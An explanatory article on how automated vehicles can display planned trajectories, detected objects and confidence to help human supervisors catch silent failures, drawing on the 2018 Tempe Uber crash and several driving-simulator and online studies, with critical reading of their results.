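# Robots and vehicles that show their plans and uncertainty to human supervisors

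## What a supervisor must notice, and what a machine can announce

Many machines that steer or move by themselves still depend on a human supervisor to notice their mistakes and step in. The supervisor may be a driver in a car that holds its own lane, a navigator on a ship that picks its own course, or the operator of a robot. Supervising is hard because the machine is usually right, and attention drifts away from things that go well. One proposed remedy is for the machine to show what it is about to do, or how sure it is, so that the supervisor can see a mistake coming. Engineers have built such displays for cars, uncrewed vehicles, ships and robots, and regulators now require some of them.

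### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph. Its operator, alone in the driver's seat, had instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras.

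| Seconds before impact | What the software computed | Where the operator was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not on the car's path | Down, towards her phone |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or driving along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then riding along the next lane | Down |
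| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Collision still ahead; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | At the road |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label, so a person walking steadily across the road kept appearing as a new object with no history of movement. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second and sounded no alert when the delay began. Uber had built in the delay because it feared false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause.

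The operator had a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. While the car was moving, it displayed the route and the car's movement, so going by that description, it showed her none of the changing labels. She was not looking at the tablet anyway. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to detect the woman and start to respond.

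The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also listed Uber's failure to guard against complacency, which means checking a machine less because it seems reliable. The operator had completed that route 73 times with the software in control. The investigators cited older research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain.

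### Why watching is hard

Supervisors watch for rare errors over long uneventful stretches, a task psychologists have studied for decades under the name of vigilance. When an error comes, they have very little time to deal with it. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a study in which 22 participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for other cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Over the drive, their detection rate fell by more than 30% and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so boredom is at most part of the explanation.

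A sample of 22 in a simulator is thin evidence by itself. A follow-up by the same team with 60 drivers, described in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), found the same pattern in a milder form. Drivers detected at best about 88% of hazards in the first ten minutes, and detection then dropped by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four production cars on real roads, with and without the automation, and timed their responses to a detection task. Performance declined more over the drive with the automation on. Responses to a test signal are only a stand-in for noticing a hazard, but the study shows that the decline is not limited to simulators.

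*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. With partial automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to take up other tasks. Their workload, the mental effort the task demanded, did not differ reliably from that of ordinary driving, which fits the stress ratings in the simulator.

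### Some terms

Engagement means paying attention to the machine's task and being ready to act. Researchers measure it by gaze, hand position, early interventions or detection of errors, and a person can do well on one measure and badly on another. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a car for 30 minutes. A human driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation, a common method in this research. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle, either a garbage bag or a balloon car, which the supervised car did nothing to avoid. Some drivers hit it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change when they began to steer, and every driver who crashed had reported high trust in the car. Gaze indicates engagement better than hand position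 does, though people can look straight at an object without noticing it.

The supervisor watches to gain situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. In Tempe, this meant seeing the woman, recognizing that she was crossing, and foreseeing that she would soon be in the car's lane. Projection matters most for anyone who has to act before an error causes an accident.

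Machines differ in how much of this they leave to the person. In Level 2 driving, the kind now common in private cars, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, an alert asking the human to take control. A car can issue that request only for a problem its software has registered. A silent failure is an error the machine does not recognise, so no warning comes. (Pipkorn uses the term more narrowly, for failures in situations that the system was designed to handle, and treats an obstacle beyond its abilities as a plain limitation. For a driver who has had no warning the difference is academic.)

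When Pipkorn staged the same obstacle on a test track with a car that first issued a takeover request, nobody crashed. The requests came 18 or 9 seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle at its current speed, a measure called time to collision. The warned drivers had already switched off the automation and were driving by hand when the obstacle appeared, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. Still, people coped well with errors that a machine could announce many seconds ahead, but silent failures are harder to handle.

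### Three signals, and the errors each can expose

Designers have tried three main kinds of announcement. A planned trajectory shows the supervisor the machine's planned path for the next few seconds, much like the guide lines on a reversing camera that bend as the steering wheel turns. A multi-step plan shows a longer sequence of actions or routes, like the list of turns on a satellite navigation screen. A confidence signal shows the machine's level of confidence in its perception or choice, like the pale circle around the user's position on a phone map, which widens when the phone's estimate is poor.

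The first two signals work differently from the third, and most of the evidence on these displays depends on that difference. A displayed plan can expose an error that the software has not detected, because a person can compare the plan with the world. If a car's software has missed a pedestrian, it will draw a path straight through the place where the pedestrian stands. Anyone who looks at both the path and the pedestrian can see the problem at once.

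The simulator experiment in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) relied on this mechanism. Its displays put boxes around the objects a car had detected, drew the car's path for the next three to five seconds, or did both. No alarm sounded during the staged failures, and the only clues were a box missing from a hazard or a path that ran into one.

A confidence signal comes from the machine's own estimates, so it can expose only the errors that those estimates flag. When the software assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate, a supervisor who trusts the signal is worse off than one who has no signal. Even with good calibration, where about 80% of the actions given 80% confidence succeed, the supervisor cannot tell from the signal which ones will fail.

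The plan is not the better signal in every case, as the Tempe crash shows. Suppose the car had drawn its path on the windscreen. When it came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, the woman had only just entered the lane to its left, and the path would have run down the empty right-hand lane. Nothing on the windscreen would have looked wrong until she was nearly in front of the car, unless the operator had predicted where she was walking and noticed that the plan did not include slowing for her. A supervisor who is shown a plan still has to predict what will happen around the vehicle and compare the plan with that prediction.

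A confidence signal might have shown something sooner. The software changed its label for the woman several times between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and an engineer could have used those changes to trigger a warning that the car's classification of an object ahead was uncertain. Operators might not have heeded it, though. Uber held back the car's braking because it was worried about false alarms, and people may learn to ignore a light that comes on every time a label changes.

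Both kinds of signal fail if nobody looks. A line on the windscreen would not have helped an operator who was looking at her phone. A sound can reach someone who is looking elsewhere, but the machine has to time it, so it again works only for errors the machine can detect.

### From signal to action

Any of these signals can prevent an accident only if it appears early enough for the supervisor to see or hear it, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Time spent on one step leaves less for the next. Displaying more information, which researchers call a higher level of transparency, may improve the decision but take longer to read.

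Drivers must also prepare before they act. Pipkorn separates this preparation, in which drivers put their hands back on the wheel and their eyes back on the road, from the intervention itself, and found that a takeover request can interfere with the preparation. For up to 15 seconds after a request, drivers on public roads looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving, and some of their glances went to the instrument panel.

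Suppose the Tempe car had shown its planned path on the windscreen as it left the bend and entered the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. Full braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds, and the NTSB calculated that a driver had to brake within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight. Assume that an attentive operator needs 0.4 seconds to look at the path, 0.6 to grasp that it continues at full speed towards a spot the woman will soon reach, 0.3 to decide, and 0.4 to press the brake with a foot already over it. These assumed times are short, and they total 1.7 seconds, so she would brake 0.2 seconds before the deadline and the car would stop in time.

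The official deadline is cautious, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. At the braking rate police measured for that road, 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, a car doing 44 mph stops in roughly 70 feet, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. By this estimate, the operator could have braked as late as 1.1 seconds before impact, which gives her about 2.8 seconds for the whole chain.

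If the supervisor had glanced at her phone for the first two seconds, her reaction would have started 1.9 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it, too late by either estimate. Some rules now require three seconds' notice before certain car manoeuvres, and a two-second glance would use up most of that time. An alarm at the moment the software registered the emergency would not have prevented the collision either. With 1.2 seconds left and 1.1 needed for braking, she would have had a tenth of a second to hear the alarm, understand it and move her foot. At best, she would have hit the woman at a lower speed.

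## A continuous display of the car's next three seconds

A display of a car's planned path can stay on all the time or appear only when the car is about to change course. The second kind is less cluttered and works well as long as the software detects that it has to steer around something. In a silent failure, the software plans no change, so this kind of display stays empty.

In 2019, Ono, Sasaki and colleagues compared the two designs in Toyota's driving simulator, a Lexus cabin inside a dome that tilts and moves to imitate the forces of driving. The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver* (2024) summarises their experiment.

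### Three markers against one arrow

A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, showed each driver a small diagram of the front of the car between the white lines of its lane. One group also saw three markers, one above the other, that continuously showed the car's sideways position 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. When the car planned to move over, the farthest marker shifted first and the nearer ones followed. The other group saw an arrow from the car's present position in the lane to its next one, but only when the planned trajectory changed.

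Whenever the car detected an object in its way, both displays added a yellow triangle 8.2 seconds before the car would otherwise have hit it. When the car failed to detect an object, neither display showed a triangle, the three markers stayed in a straight column, and no arrow appeared.

The researchers recruited 48 people from within the company and put 24 in each group. They told the drivers to keep their hands off the wheel, to watch the traffic constantly because the system had limits, and to take over if necessary. The simulated route was 25 km of urban expressway. During the first ten minutes, the drivers got used to the car and practised taking control. Over the next ten minutes, the car overtook slower vehicles and steered around an object without help. About 20 minutes into the drive, it failed to detect an object in its path.

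| | Markers, always on | Arrow, only for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who avoided the object | 19 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Average time to collision when they took hold of the wheel | 4.02 s | 2.20 s |
| Average time to collision when they overrode the steering | 3.11 s | 2.02 s |

Drivers with the markers took hold of the wheel 1.8 seconds sooner than drivers with the arrow, and steered 1.1 seconds sooner. The time between taking hold and steering was about 0.9 seconds with the markers and about 0.2 with the arrow. These gaps are rough because they are differences between averages from slightly different sets of drivers. Still, they suggest that people with the markers had time to prepare before they had to steer, while people with the arrow grabbed the wheel and swerved almost in one movement.

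With so few drivers, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The gap in avoidance is 34 percentage points, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 to 58. Ono and colleagues also discarded the data of four drivers, three of whom had the markers, because of abnormal values. In the worst case, which is unlikely, those three all crashed and the fourth avoided the object. Including them would then make the result 19 of 24 drivers avoiding the object with the markers and 14 of 24 without, a gap that chance could easily produce.

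### What the drivers may have noticed

When the average driver in the marker group took hold of the wheel, the object was 4.02 seconds away. The farthest marker showed where the car would be in three seconds, so it was still about a second short of the object and would have reached it at about the moment the average driver began to steer. This timing doesn't fit very well with the obvious explanation that drivers saw the path run into the object.

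Drivers more likely noticed that the markers didn't show a swerve they expected, though this is an inference from the averages. They had already watched the car avoid one object, when a triangle appeared and then the markers shifted sideways. When a second object came closer and the markers stayed in line, they could tell that the shift was overdue. Some drivers must have reacted later than the average, and for them the marker may well have reached the object first.

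The time left before impact is also evidence against the obvious explanation. Drivers with the arrow began to steer about two seconds before impact on average, and 10 of the 23 crashed. A driver who waited for the three-second marker to reach the object, then took a second to decide and act, would also have begun to steer about two seconds before impact. Three seconds of preview may help a driver who knows what normal avoidance looks like more than one who waits for the path to touch something.

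Both displays announced avoidance manoeuvres at the same moments, so drivers with the arrow had the same chance to notice the missing triangle and the missing manoeuvre. Ono and colleagues recognised this and concluded that constant indication makes the absence easier to act on. In their account, the markers let drivers see that the car was not going around the object, while drivers with the arrow had no information about the path and realised what was happening only when a collision was imminent. An empty display is ambiguous because the arrow might still appear, whereas a straight column of markers at least rules out a swerve in the next three seconds.

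Ono and colleagues also offered a more speculative idea, based on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action. Wegner found that people feel responsible for an action when a matching thought came just before it, even if they did not perform it. A constant preview might give the driver such a thought before every movement of the car. The driver would then feel responsible for the driving and keep checking the road, as people do when they steer themselves. The experiment did not test this idea, which they left for later work. It compared the two groups on steering and collisions, so it can't show whether the markers changed where drivers looked, which would be a simpler explanation.

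An older experiment at the Technical University of Munich shows how much the usefulness of a missing mark depends on the supervisor noticing its absence. Weißgerber, Damböck and colleagues, in *Erprobung einer kontaktanalogen Anzeige für Fahrerassistenzsysteme beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, had 24 people supervise a simulated car on a motorway, once with an augmented-reality head-up display and once without. The display attached its marks to objects in the scene. It drew the path along the lane, bracketed the vehicle ahead, and framed each speed sign the car had recognised about three seconds before the car passed it. At one point the car missed a sign that lowered the limit from 120 to 100 km/h, and no frame appeared.

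With the display, 11 of the 24 drivers intervened, and without it 10 did. The six who intervened on both drives acted earlier with the display, as one would expect if they were waiting for the frame. The display did not help people who were not checking. Eight of the 13 drivers who failed to intervene with the display never looked at the sign, compared with three of the 14 who failed to intervene without it. Weißgerber and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's state may have made people trust it more. The numbers are small, and a missed speed limit is a weaker reason to act than an object in the road, so some drivers may have seen the sign and not cared.

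### When the path itself goes wrong

The preview works more directly for errors that appear in the drawn path. For example, the software may misjudge where the lane is, so the car slowly drifts out of it. Spießl (2011), in *Assessment and Support of Error Recognition in Automated Driving*, designed a display for this case at BMW's research division and called it the Magic Carpet. It was a translucent strip on the road, as wide as the car and as long as the distance the car would cover in three seconds, which is 50 metres at 60 km/h.

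Most test drivers understood a plain central strip at once, but it took several attempts to arrive at that shape. An early version showed the future tracks of the wheels, which test drivers mistook for road markings, especially the temporary lines at roadworks. Showing both the tracks and a central strip looked overloaded, and marking the whole lane did not work because the mark had no visible connection to the car.

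Spießl simulated the drift with a simple formula, y = 0.0000562x², where x is the distance in metres since the error began and y is the sideways offset in metres. The offset reaches one metre after about 133 metres of road, or eight seconds at 60 km/h. The error appears first at the far end of the strip, so the display shows each offset three seconds before the car reaches it. By the formula, when the far end is one metre out of line, the car is only 39 centimetres out. The display helps little at the start, because after the first 50 metres the far end is off by 14 centimetres, which few people would notice at that distance.

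In the user study, people recognised errors best when augmented reality showed the strip on the road itself. To notice a drift, a driver has to compare the path with the lane, and can do this at a glance when both are in the same place. The Toyota markers sat in a separate diagram that did not contain the undetected object, so users had to look at both the road and the diagram and combine the two.

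Spießl also found that drivers recognised errors better when they could feel the steering wheel move. Similarly, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) report in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better ...?* that after a silent failure, drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers with their hands off. Every hands-on driver responded before the car drifted over the lane boundary.

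Pipkorn, by contrast, found that holding the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier around an obstacle the car had missed. The two results are compatible if holding the wheel helps mainly with errors that drivers can feel through it. The wheel turns the wrong way when the car drifts, but it stays still when the car heads straight for an object it hasn't detected. If this explanation is right, a drawn path would be most useful to drivers whose hands are off the wheel and for obstacles the car has missed. That was the situation in Toyota's simulator, and the benefit could be smaller for someone already holding the wheel.

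### The missing comparison

Nobody in the Toyota experiment drove without a display, so the experiment could not measure how much either display reduced collisions. The US Department of Transportation overlooked this when it reported that the two displays can reduce collisions by 56 to 90%. Those figures are the shares of drivers who avoided the object with the arrow and with the markers. The arrow may have been better than no display, or worse if drivers relied on it to appear.

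All the participants worked for the company, 41 of the 48 were men, and they had just heard that the system had limits. Each encountered one failure, about 20 minutes after starting. That is less than the 40 minutes over which attention declined in the vigilance experiments, and far less than the months an owner takes to get used to a car. Ono and colleagues asked whether the benefit would last once drivers were fully used to the automation and the markers.

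Staging only one failure keeps it a surprise. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures can become practised at responding to them. Repeated failures give a better estimate of how fast each person reacts, but after the first one the driver expects another. A single failure yields only one reaction per person, which is partly why the Toyota result is so imprecise.

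Jung's laboratory at Kennesaw State University sought to make the comparison that Toyota's experiment lacked. *Walking the Line*, a project abstract, describes a simulator experiment in which people supervised an automated car with or without an augmented-reality display of its planned route, to see who would catch a silent failure in time. In *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) studied how such a projection affects drivers' responses to silent failures. Wang and colleagues cite research as evidence that projected trajectories improve takeovers, but criticise the earlier experiments for using few kinds of display and fairly simple hazards. In 2026 they tested the path and the boxes around detected objects separately.

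A displayed path might also influence which way a driver swerves. *GPS Effect on a Take-Over Response from a Level-2 Automated Vehicle*, another project from Jung's laboratory, put drivers at a T-junction where they had to take over to avoid a crash. The hypothesis was that they would turn the wheel in the direction of the displayed route. If that proves right, the display has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a driver who swerves right to follow the line is copying part of a plan that was leading to a crash.

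*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022), another study from Munich, provides the clearest comparison of driving with and without such a display. In a simulated city drive, 52 people each met two unannounced malfunctions, one affecting speed and one affecting steering. Some drivers had an augmented-reality display and the others an ordinary one. Those with augmented reality took over sooner and crashed less often. They also looked less at the instrument cluster and trusted the system more, and they did not report a higher workload.

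The display placed driving information where it belonged in the scene, so the result supports augmented reality in general and can't be attributed to the drawn path alone. Many drivers crashed with either display, which the researchers took as a sign that partially automated cars in cities need some further safeguard. The crashes are also a reason for caution about the 19 of 21 in Toyota's simulator, because comparing a plan with the world is easier on an expressway with a single object in the lane than on a city street, where far more might matter.

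### Judging a path in a photograph

Researchers in Australia tested a much larger group, 394 drivers, in a 2023 online experiment instead of a simulator. The drivers looked at photographs of traffic with a car's planned path drawn on the road, a display the researchers called the shared intended pathway. The path's colour showed whether the car planned to accelerate (green), cruise (yellow) or brake (red). The planned manoeuvre was safe in some photographs and led towards a crash in others. Some versions of the display also had blue boxes around the road users and signs that the car had detected. For each of six photographs, the drivers answered whether a human needed to intervene.

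They were right 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their trust followed the path too, averaging 5.5 out of 7 for safe manoeuvres and 2.2 for unsafe ones. So people can read such a path after a short explanation, which is worth knowing, since a display that confuses people in a photograph would hardly help them at speed. (The 87% covers 3,151 answers, or eight per driver, so it may include two practice trials.)

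The boxes had no significant effect on accuracy, speed or trust. This is weak evidence about boxes in general, because the safe and unsafe versions of a scene had boxes around the same road users and differed only in the path. The boxes therefore could not help a driver decide whether to intervene. A fair test would have needed scenes in which the car failed to detect someone and showed no box around them.

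The 87% is not an estimate of how many silent failures a driver would catch. The researchers had explained the display, shown an example of each answer and let people practise with feedback. Each photograph then stayed on the screen until they answered, with a question that made it clear there was something to judge. A supervisor in a moving car has to think of asking that question herself, and has to be looking at the right moment after a long stretch in which every path was fine.

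She also has less time. People took an average of 4.8 seconds to answer when the manoeuvre was unsafe and 6.0 when it was safe. Those times include moving a cursor and clicking, so they overstate how long the judgement takes, but 4.8 seconds is longer than the whole three-second preview in Toyota's simulator. Participants also made more mistakes on the unsafe pictures than on the safe ones, and those are the mistakes that cause crashes on the road. As in Toyota's experiment, everyone saw the path, so we don't know how many of the unsafe scenes people would have recognised from the traffic alone.

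A later online experiment, *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving*, tested the pathway and object recognition with video. Video shows how a situation develops, which a photograph can't. But using video doesn't by itself make failures as rare as they are on the road, and that rarity changes what an accuracy of 87% would mean. Suppose a driver judges 1,000 planned paths, one of which is unsafe, and is right 87% of the time about both safe and unsafe paths. She will probably catch the unsafe one, but she will also intervene needlessly about 130 times. Most drivers would soon tire of this and wait for stronger evidence before intervening. They would then catch fewer of the real failures, or catch them later.

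## Showing what the car sees against showing what it will do

The Australian study with photographs did not settle whether boxes around detected objects help drivers. In April 2026 Wang and colleagues published a fairer test, in which no box appeared around a hazard that the simulated car had missed. Some drivers saw the boxes, some the car's planned path, some both, and some no display. Toyota's experiment had not included a condition without a display.

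### Four displays and six failures

The 48 drivers, half of them women, were 23 to 42 years old and familiar with systems like Tesla's Autopilot. Each used one display, either by day or by night, so 12 people tried each display, only six of them at night. The boxes had text labels and were yellow around lights and signs, blue around pedestrians, and red around vehicles and obstacles. The path was a translucent green line, shaded to show the car's safety margin for braking and steering.

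Everyone met the same six failures, in varying order. Three involved hazards visible from a distance: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and a construction zone. The other three involved hazards that were hidden at first: a pedestrian behind an advertising board, another behind a parked car, and traffic behind trees and fences at a junction where the car turned left. Either the hazard or the object hiding it came into view 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

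A missing box around a pedestrian and a planned path that runs through the pedestrian can show the same failure at different times. If the car normally boxes pedestrians 100 metres away, a pedestrian without a box at that distance is already a warning. But the driver has to notice the missing box, perhaps in a street full of boxes, and then work out whether it matters, since an unboxed person who stays on the pavement is in no danger. The path is easier to interpret but shows the problem later, because at 50 km/h a line that covers three to five seconds reaches only 42 to 69 metres ahead.

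Neither display helps much with a hidden hazard until it emerges. A supervisor can't notice that a pedestrian has no box while the pedestrian is still behind a parked car, and a path that continues past the car looks normal, as a drawn path would have at first in Tempe.

The automated drive was a recording of experimenters driving the route by hand in the simulation software, which a program played back with the marks added. If the participant turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past 10% of its travel, the simulator paused. The participant then filled in questionnaires about awareness, trust and perceived safety, and the simulation skipped the rest of that failure.

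### What changed, and what did not

The first three columns of results compare each display with having none.

| | Boxes | Path | Boxes and path | Night instead of day | Hidden instead of visible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated situation awareness | +0.61 | No clear change | No clear change | −0.25 | No clear change |
| Trust | No clear change | +15.5 | +20.8 | −7.6 | −8.2 |
| Odds of taking over | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | About 1/15 | About 1/9 |
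| Time left at takeover | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | −0.59 s | −1.06 s |

Awareness ratings ran from 2.3 to 7, and most lay within about a point of the average, so 0.61 is a fair-sized difference. Awareness was also rated 0.45 higher with boxes alone than with boxes and a path. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 91 and averaged 46.

Darkness and hidden hazards had large effects on whether drivers took over, but the type of display had no significant main effect. The odds of taking over at night were one fifteenth of the odds by day, so a driver with a 95% chance of taking over by day would have about a 56% chance at night. Hiding the hazard cut more than a second from the time left at takeover, which averaged only 1.1 seconds.

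Wang and colleagues also describe a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers trust the car less in the dark and are more aware. Their results support the lower trust but not the higher awareness, since drivers rated their awareness lower at night. Drivers did tense their arm or leg muscles more often during night-time failures, which suggests they were readier to act, but they still took over less often and later than by day.

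The experiment counted a takeover as successful once the driver began to respond, and the simulator skipped the rest, so it's unknown whether the driver would have avoided the hazard. With brakes as good as those assumed for the Tempe road, a car at 30 mph has to begin full braking about 0.7 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The average was 1.1 seconds, so some of the successes would probably have been collisions. The count of successes is also a little uncertain. Six failures for each of 48 drivers makes 288, but the summary of results covers only 218, with takeovers in 186, and the paper doesn't account for the other 70.

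The researchers classed takeovers outside the failures as errors, but they did not compare the displays on these errors. The comparison therefore omits one of the main drawbacks of a missing-box cue, which is unnecessary braking. A driver who reacts to every unboxed pedestrian will catch the dangerous cases but will also brake for people who were never going to step off the pavement.

The displays may still have helped. The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. The summary lists 32 failures in which nobody took over, or about eight per display if they were spread evenly. A display that prevented half of its eight would have saved four pedestrians or cars, and a difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

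The statistical model behind the result also controls for each driver's awareness rating. If boxes help drivers take over by making them more aware, comparing drivers at the same level of awareness removes that benefit from the result. A plain count of takeovers for each display would have been better evidence, but the paper doesn't give one.

### Does awareness explain the takeovers?

Wang and colleagues looked for the benefit with a path analysis, which splits the effect of a display into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate step is awareness. In their model, having boxes raised awareness by 0.840, and each unit of awareness went with an increase of 0.512 in the driver's tendency to take over. Multiplying the two gives 0.43, the indirect effect of boxes on takeovers through awareness. (The units belong to the model and have no everyday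 meaning, so only the comparisons matter.)

All three displays had a significant indirect effect on takeover success, through awareness. None had a significant direct effect, meaning an effect by any other route. The researchers describe this as consistent with "full mediation", in which the displays help only by improving awareness. The sum of the direct and indirect effects is the best available estimate of what each display did overall, but the paper doesn't report it.

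| Display, compared with none | Effect through awareness | Effect by other routes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Boxes and path | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

For boxes, the direct and indirect effects add up to about the size of the indirect effect, as full mediation would imply. For the path alone, the two effects cancel out. Drivers shown a path felt more aware, and drivers who felt more aware took over more often, yet drivers shown a path were no more likely to take over than drivers shown nothing. The path may have made drivers feel more aware without making them more likely to catch the failure. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm this, as the 95% confidence interval for the path's direct effect runs from −1.00 to 0.31. The interval for boxes is just as wide, so "full mediation" is too strong a claim for them as well.

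The evidence that the display affects awareness is also stronger than the evidence that awareness affects takeovers. The researchers chose which display each driver saw, so a difference in awareness between the groups is probably an effect of the display. But they could not control how aware each driver was. An alert or skilled driver may both report high awareness and react quickly, so high awareness and quick takeovers could go together without one causing the other.

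A more serious problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they knew how it had gone. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian has more reason to say that she understood the situation than one who has just hit a pedestrian, so the takeover may have raised the rating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can bias such answers.

People's ratings of their own awareness can be misleading. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Sydney in which participants covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their situation awareness higher, but they travelled further before reacting both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicators on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out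 from behind a sign. A display might also make people feel more aware while slowing their reactions.

Brain recordings give the ratings in Wang's experiment some independent support. During the failure, drivers who reported higher awareness had weaker alpha waves over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. Weak alpha waves there usually accompany visual attention. However, the connection was loose, and the statistical model that included it explained only about 5% of the variation.

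Only boxes had a significant indirect effect through awareness on the time left at takeover, and the path narrowly missed significance. That model also fits the data less well, with one fit measure at 3.9, above the researchers' own limit of 3 for an acceptable fit.

### Why might two displays be worse than one?

Drivers who saw both boxes and a path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw boxes alone. In principle, showing both should help most, because a driver who sees that a pedestrian has no box can check the path to see whether the car is heading towards that pedestrian. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra marks overloaded people or interfered with each other, but this is a guess, since they did not measure workload with a questionnaire. The path might also have drawn attention to the lane ahead and away from the pavements, where a missing box would give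 the earliest warning, but this can't be checked without recordings of where drivers looked.

The difference may also be due to chance, since it comes from two groups of 12. Its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87, so the true difference could be trivial. The results also give no reason to think that drivers with both displays reacted later. The direct and indirect effects on the time left at takeover add up to 0.45 for the combination, compared with 0.30 for boxes and 0.28 for the path, though the direct effects could all be due to chance.

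An earlier online experiment suggests the opposite. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people a video of a ride through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany. Different viewers saw different combinations of three layers. One coloured the objects the car had detected, another showed what the car expected pedestrians and other vehicles to do, and a third showed the car's own path. Seeing the detected objects improved viewers' reported understanding of the situation, but only when they also saw the path.

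The layer showing predictions about other people raised ratings of clutter from 2.5 to 4.2 out of 7 and mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 out of 20, while the path and the detected objects had no such clear effects. This suggests that a display can show only detections and a path without overwhelming people. But the viewers were watching as passengers and never had to search for an error, such as an object the display failed to mark, which takes more effort than watching a ride go well.

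### Trust in a car that keeps failing

In Wang's experiment, drivers rated their trust after each of six events in which the car failed to notice a hazard. Drivers who could see the car's planned path still trusted it more than drivers who couldn't, by 15.5 points, or by 20.8 points when the display also showed boxes. This higher trust seems alarming at first, because seeing that a car plans to drive through a pedestrian is hardly a reason to trust it more.

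Drivers may have trusted the car more because they expected to see its mistakes coming, which would be a sensible reason. Every driver had already experienced one failure in a practice session with the same display, so they knew that the car could miss things and what a miss looked like on the screen. Between failures, the display was accurate and the car drove properly, so they had also seen the path work. In the Australian photographs, trust did fall sharply when the path led towards a crash.

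On that reading, drivers who were shown the path should have caught more failures, but the estimated effect of the path alone is close to zero. Although the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit, it gives better evidence that the path raised trust than that it made drivers safer. A designer who had only these results would have to treat the added trust as a drawback.

The practice failure makes it harder to judge how large that drawback would be on the road. A failure in practice, then six more over perhaps half an hour, each followed by questions about awareness, would keep almost anyone on guard. In the Toyota experiment that the US Department of Transportation summarised, drivers met a single surprise failure, and far more of them crashed with one display than with the other. Frequent failures may have helped Wang's drivers without a display to keep up with the rest, and they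 left little time for anyone to become complacent. An owner who trusts the car a little more, and then sees no failure for six months, may look at the road less, and an experiment like this can't detect that.

### The same path, with nobody supervising

Two video studies tested a displayed path without any failures for viewers to catch. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, first showed 280 people an animated ride through a city. Lines marked the car's path and the expected paths of other vehicles, in 12 designs that varied in shape, colour and transparency. Some people saw no lines. None of the designs significantly changed trust, perceived safety or mental workload. A single line was easier to understand than a pair of lines marking the edges of a vehicle, and one viewer thought people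 could easily mistake the pair for headlights.

The follow-up used real footage and 238 new viewers, who saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both, or neither. The car's path was blue where the software's uncertainty was low and red where it was high. Viewers who saw this path rated their trust at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for those who didn't. Overall situation awareness did not differ, although scores on the questionnaire's understanding section were slightly higher with the path. In Wang's main analysis, trust also rose with the path, with no clear change in awareness.

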